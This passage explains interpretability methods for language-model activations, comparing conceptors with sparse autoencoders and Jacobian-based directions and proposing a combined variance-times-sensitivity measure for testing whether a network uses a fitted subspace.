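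People who use sparse autoencoders hope that each direction in the dictionary has its own interpretation, but a conceptor's axes needn't mean anything separately. If two axes have the same eigenvalue, there is no point in naming them, because any other perpendicular pair in the same plane would work equally well. The claim for a conceptor is only that the whole graded region belongs to the concept. This is a more modest claim, but it is harder to refute by looking at examples.

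Sparse autoencoders can still miss low-variance directions, because their training also minimises reconstruction error. Leaving out a feature with a variance of 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the average squared error, while including it makes the representation less sparse. However, sparse autoencoders can give separate directions to a topic and a sentiment that a conceptor would keep in the same region.

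In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders are expensive to train and have no algebra for combining features. The evidence on steering is also mixed. Razdan and Balamurugan cite the AxBench benchmark, where even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, according to its subtitle. In the robot experiments, steering with conceptors worked better than steering with individual learned features. But good steering doesn't prove that the subspaces or the learned features are meaningful, for the reasons already given.

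*A conceptor by any other name* proposes using conceptors to map the whole activation space. The experimenter would fit a broad conceptor for persona, remove it, do the same for emotion, language and part of speech, and study what is left. This would divide the space into large labelled regions instead of thousands of small features. But the regions can overlap. In most of the models tested, removing sentiment also removes about 30% of the average squared length of the depression axes. How much of the space seems to belong to each concept would therefore depend on which one was removed first.

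A third approach defines directions by their effect on the network's output. The *Jacobian* J of the later layers lists how much each output changes when each coordinate of h changes slightly. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues mention work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who average such Jacobians to find representations that a model can put into words and that take part in its internal reasoning. This approach addresses whether anything later in the network responds to a direction, which a conceptor leaves open.

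In the earlier example, topic has a variance of 100 and sentiment has a variance of 0.1. Suppose a later score changes by 0.01 per unit of topic and 5 per unit of sentiment. A conceptor ranks topic first, while the Jacobian ranks sentiment first. But the Jacobian describes the effects of small changes, whereas steering often makes large ones, and averaging it across contexts can cancel an effect that is positive in some and negative in others. It can also give a high rank to a dormant direction, one that would affect the output if activations moved along it, though they rarely do.

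Combining the two measures removes some of these errors. For a conceptor axis u with variance r, the quantity

r‖Ju‖²

estimates how much the output varies because of natural variation along that axis. It is 0.01 for topic and 2.5 for sentiment in the example. In the patching illusion it is zero for both coordinates, since one has no effect and the other has no variance. An experimenter could calculate it for every axis of an existing conceptor. High values along the axes with large gains would be better evidence that the network uses the fitted subspace than either high variance or successful steering.
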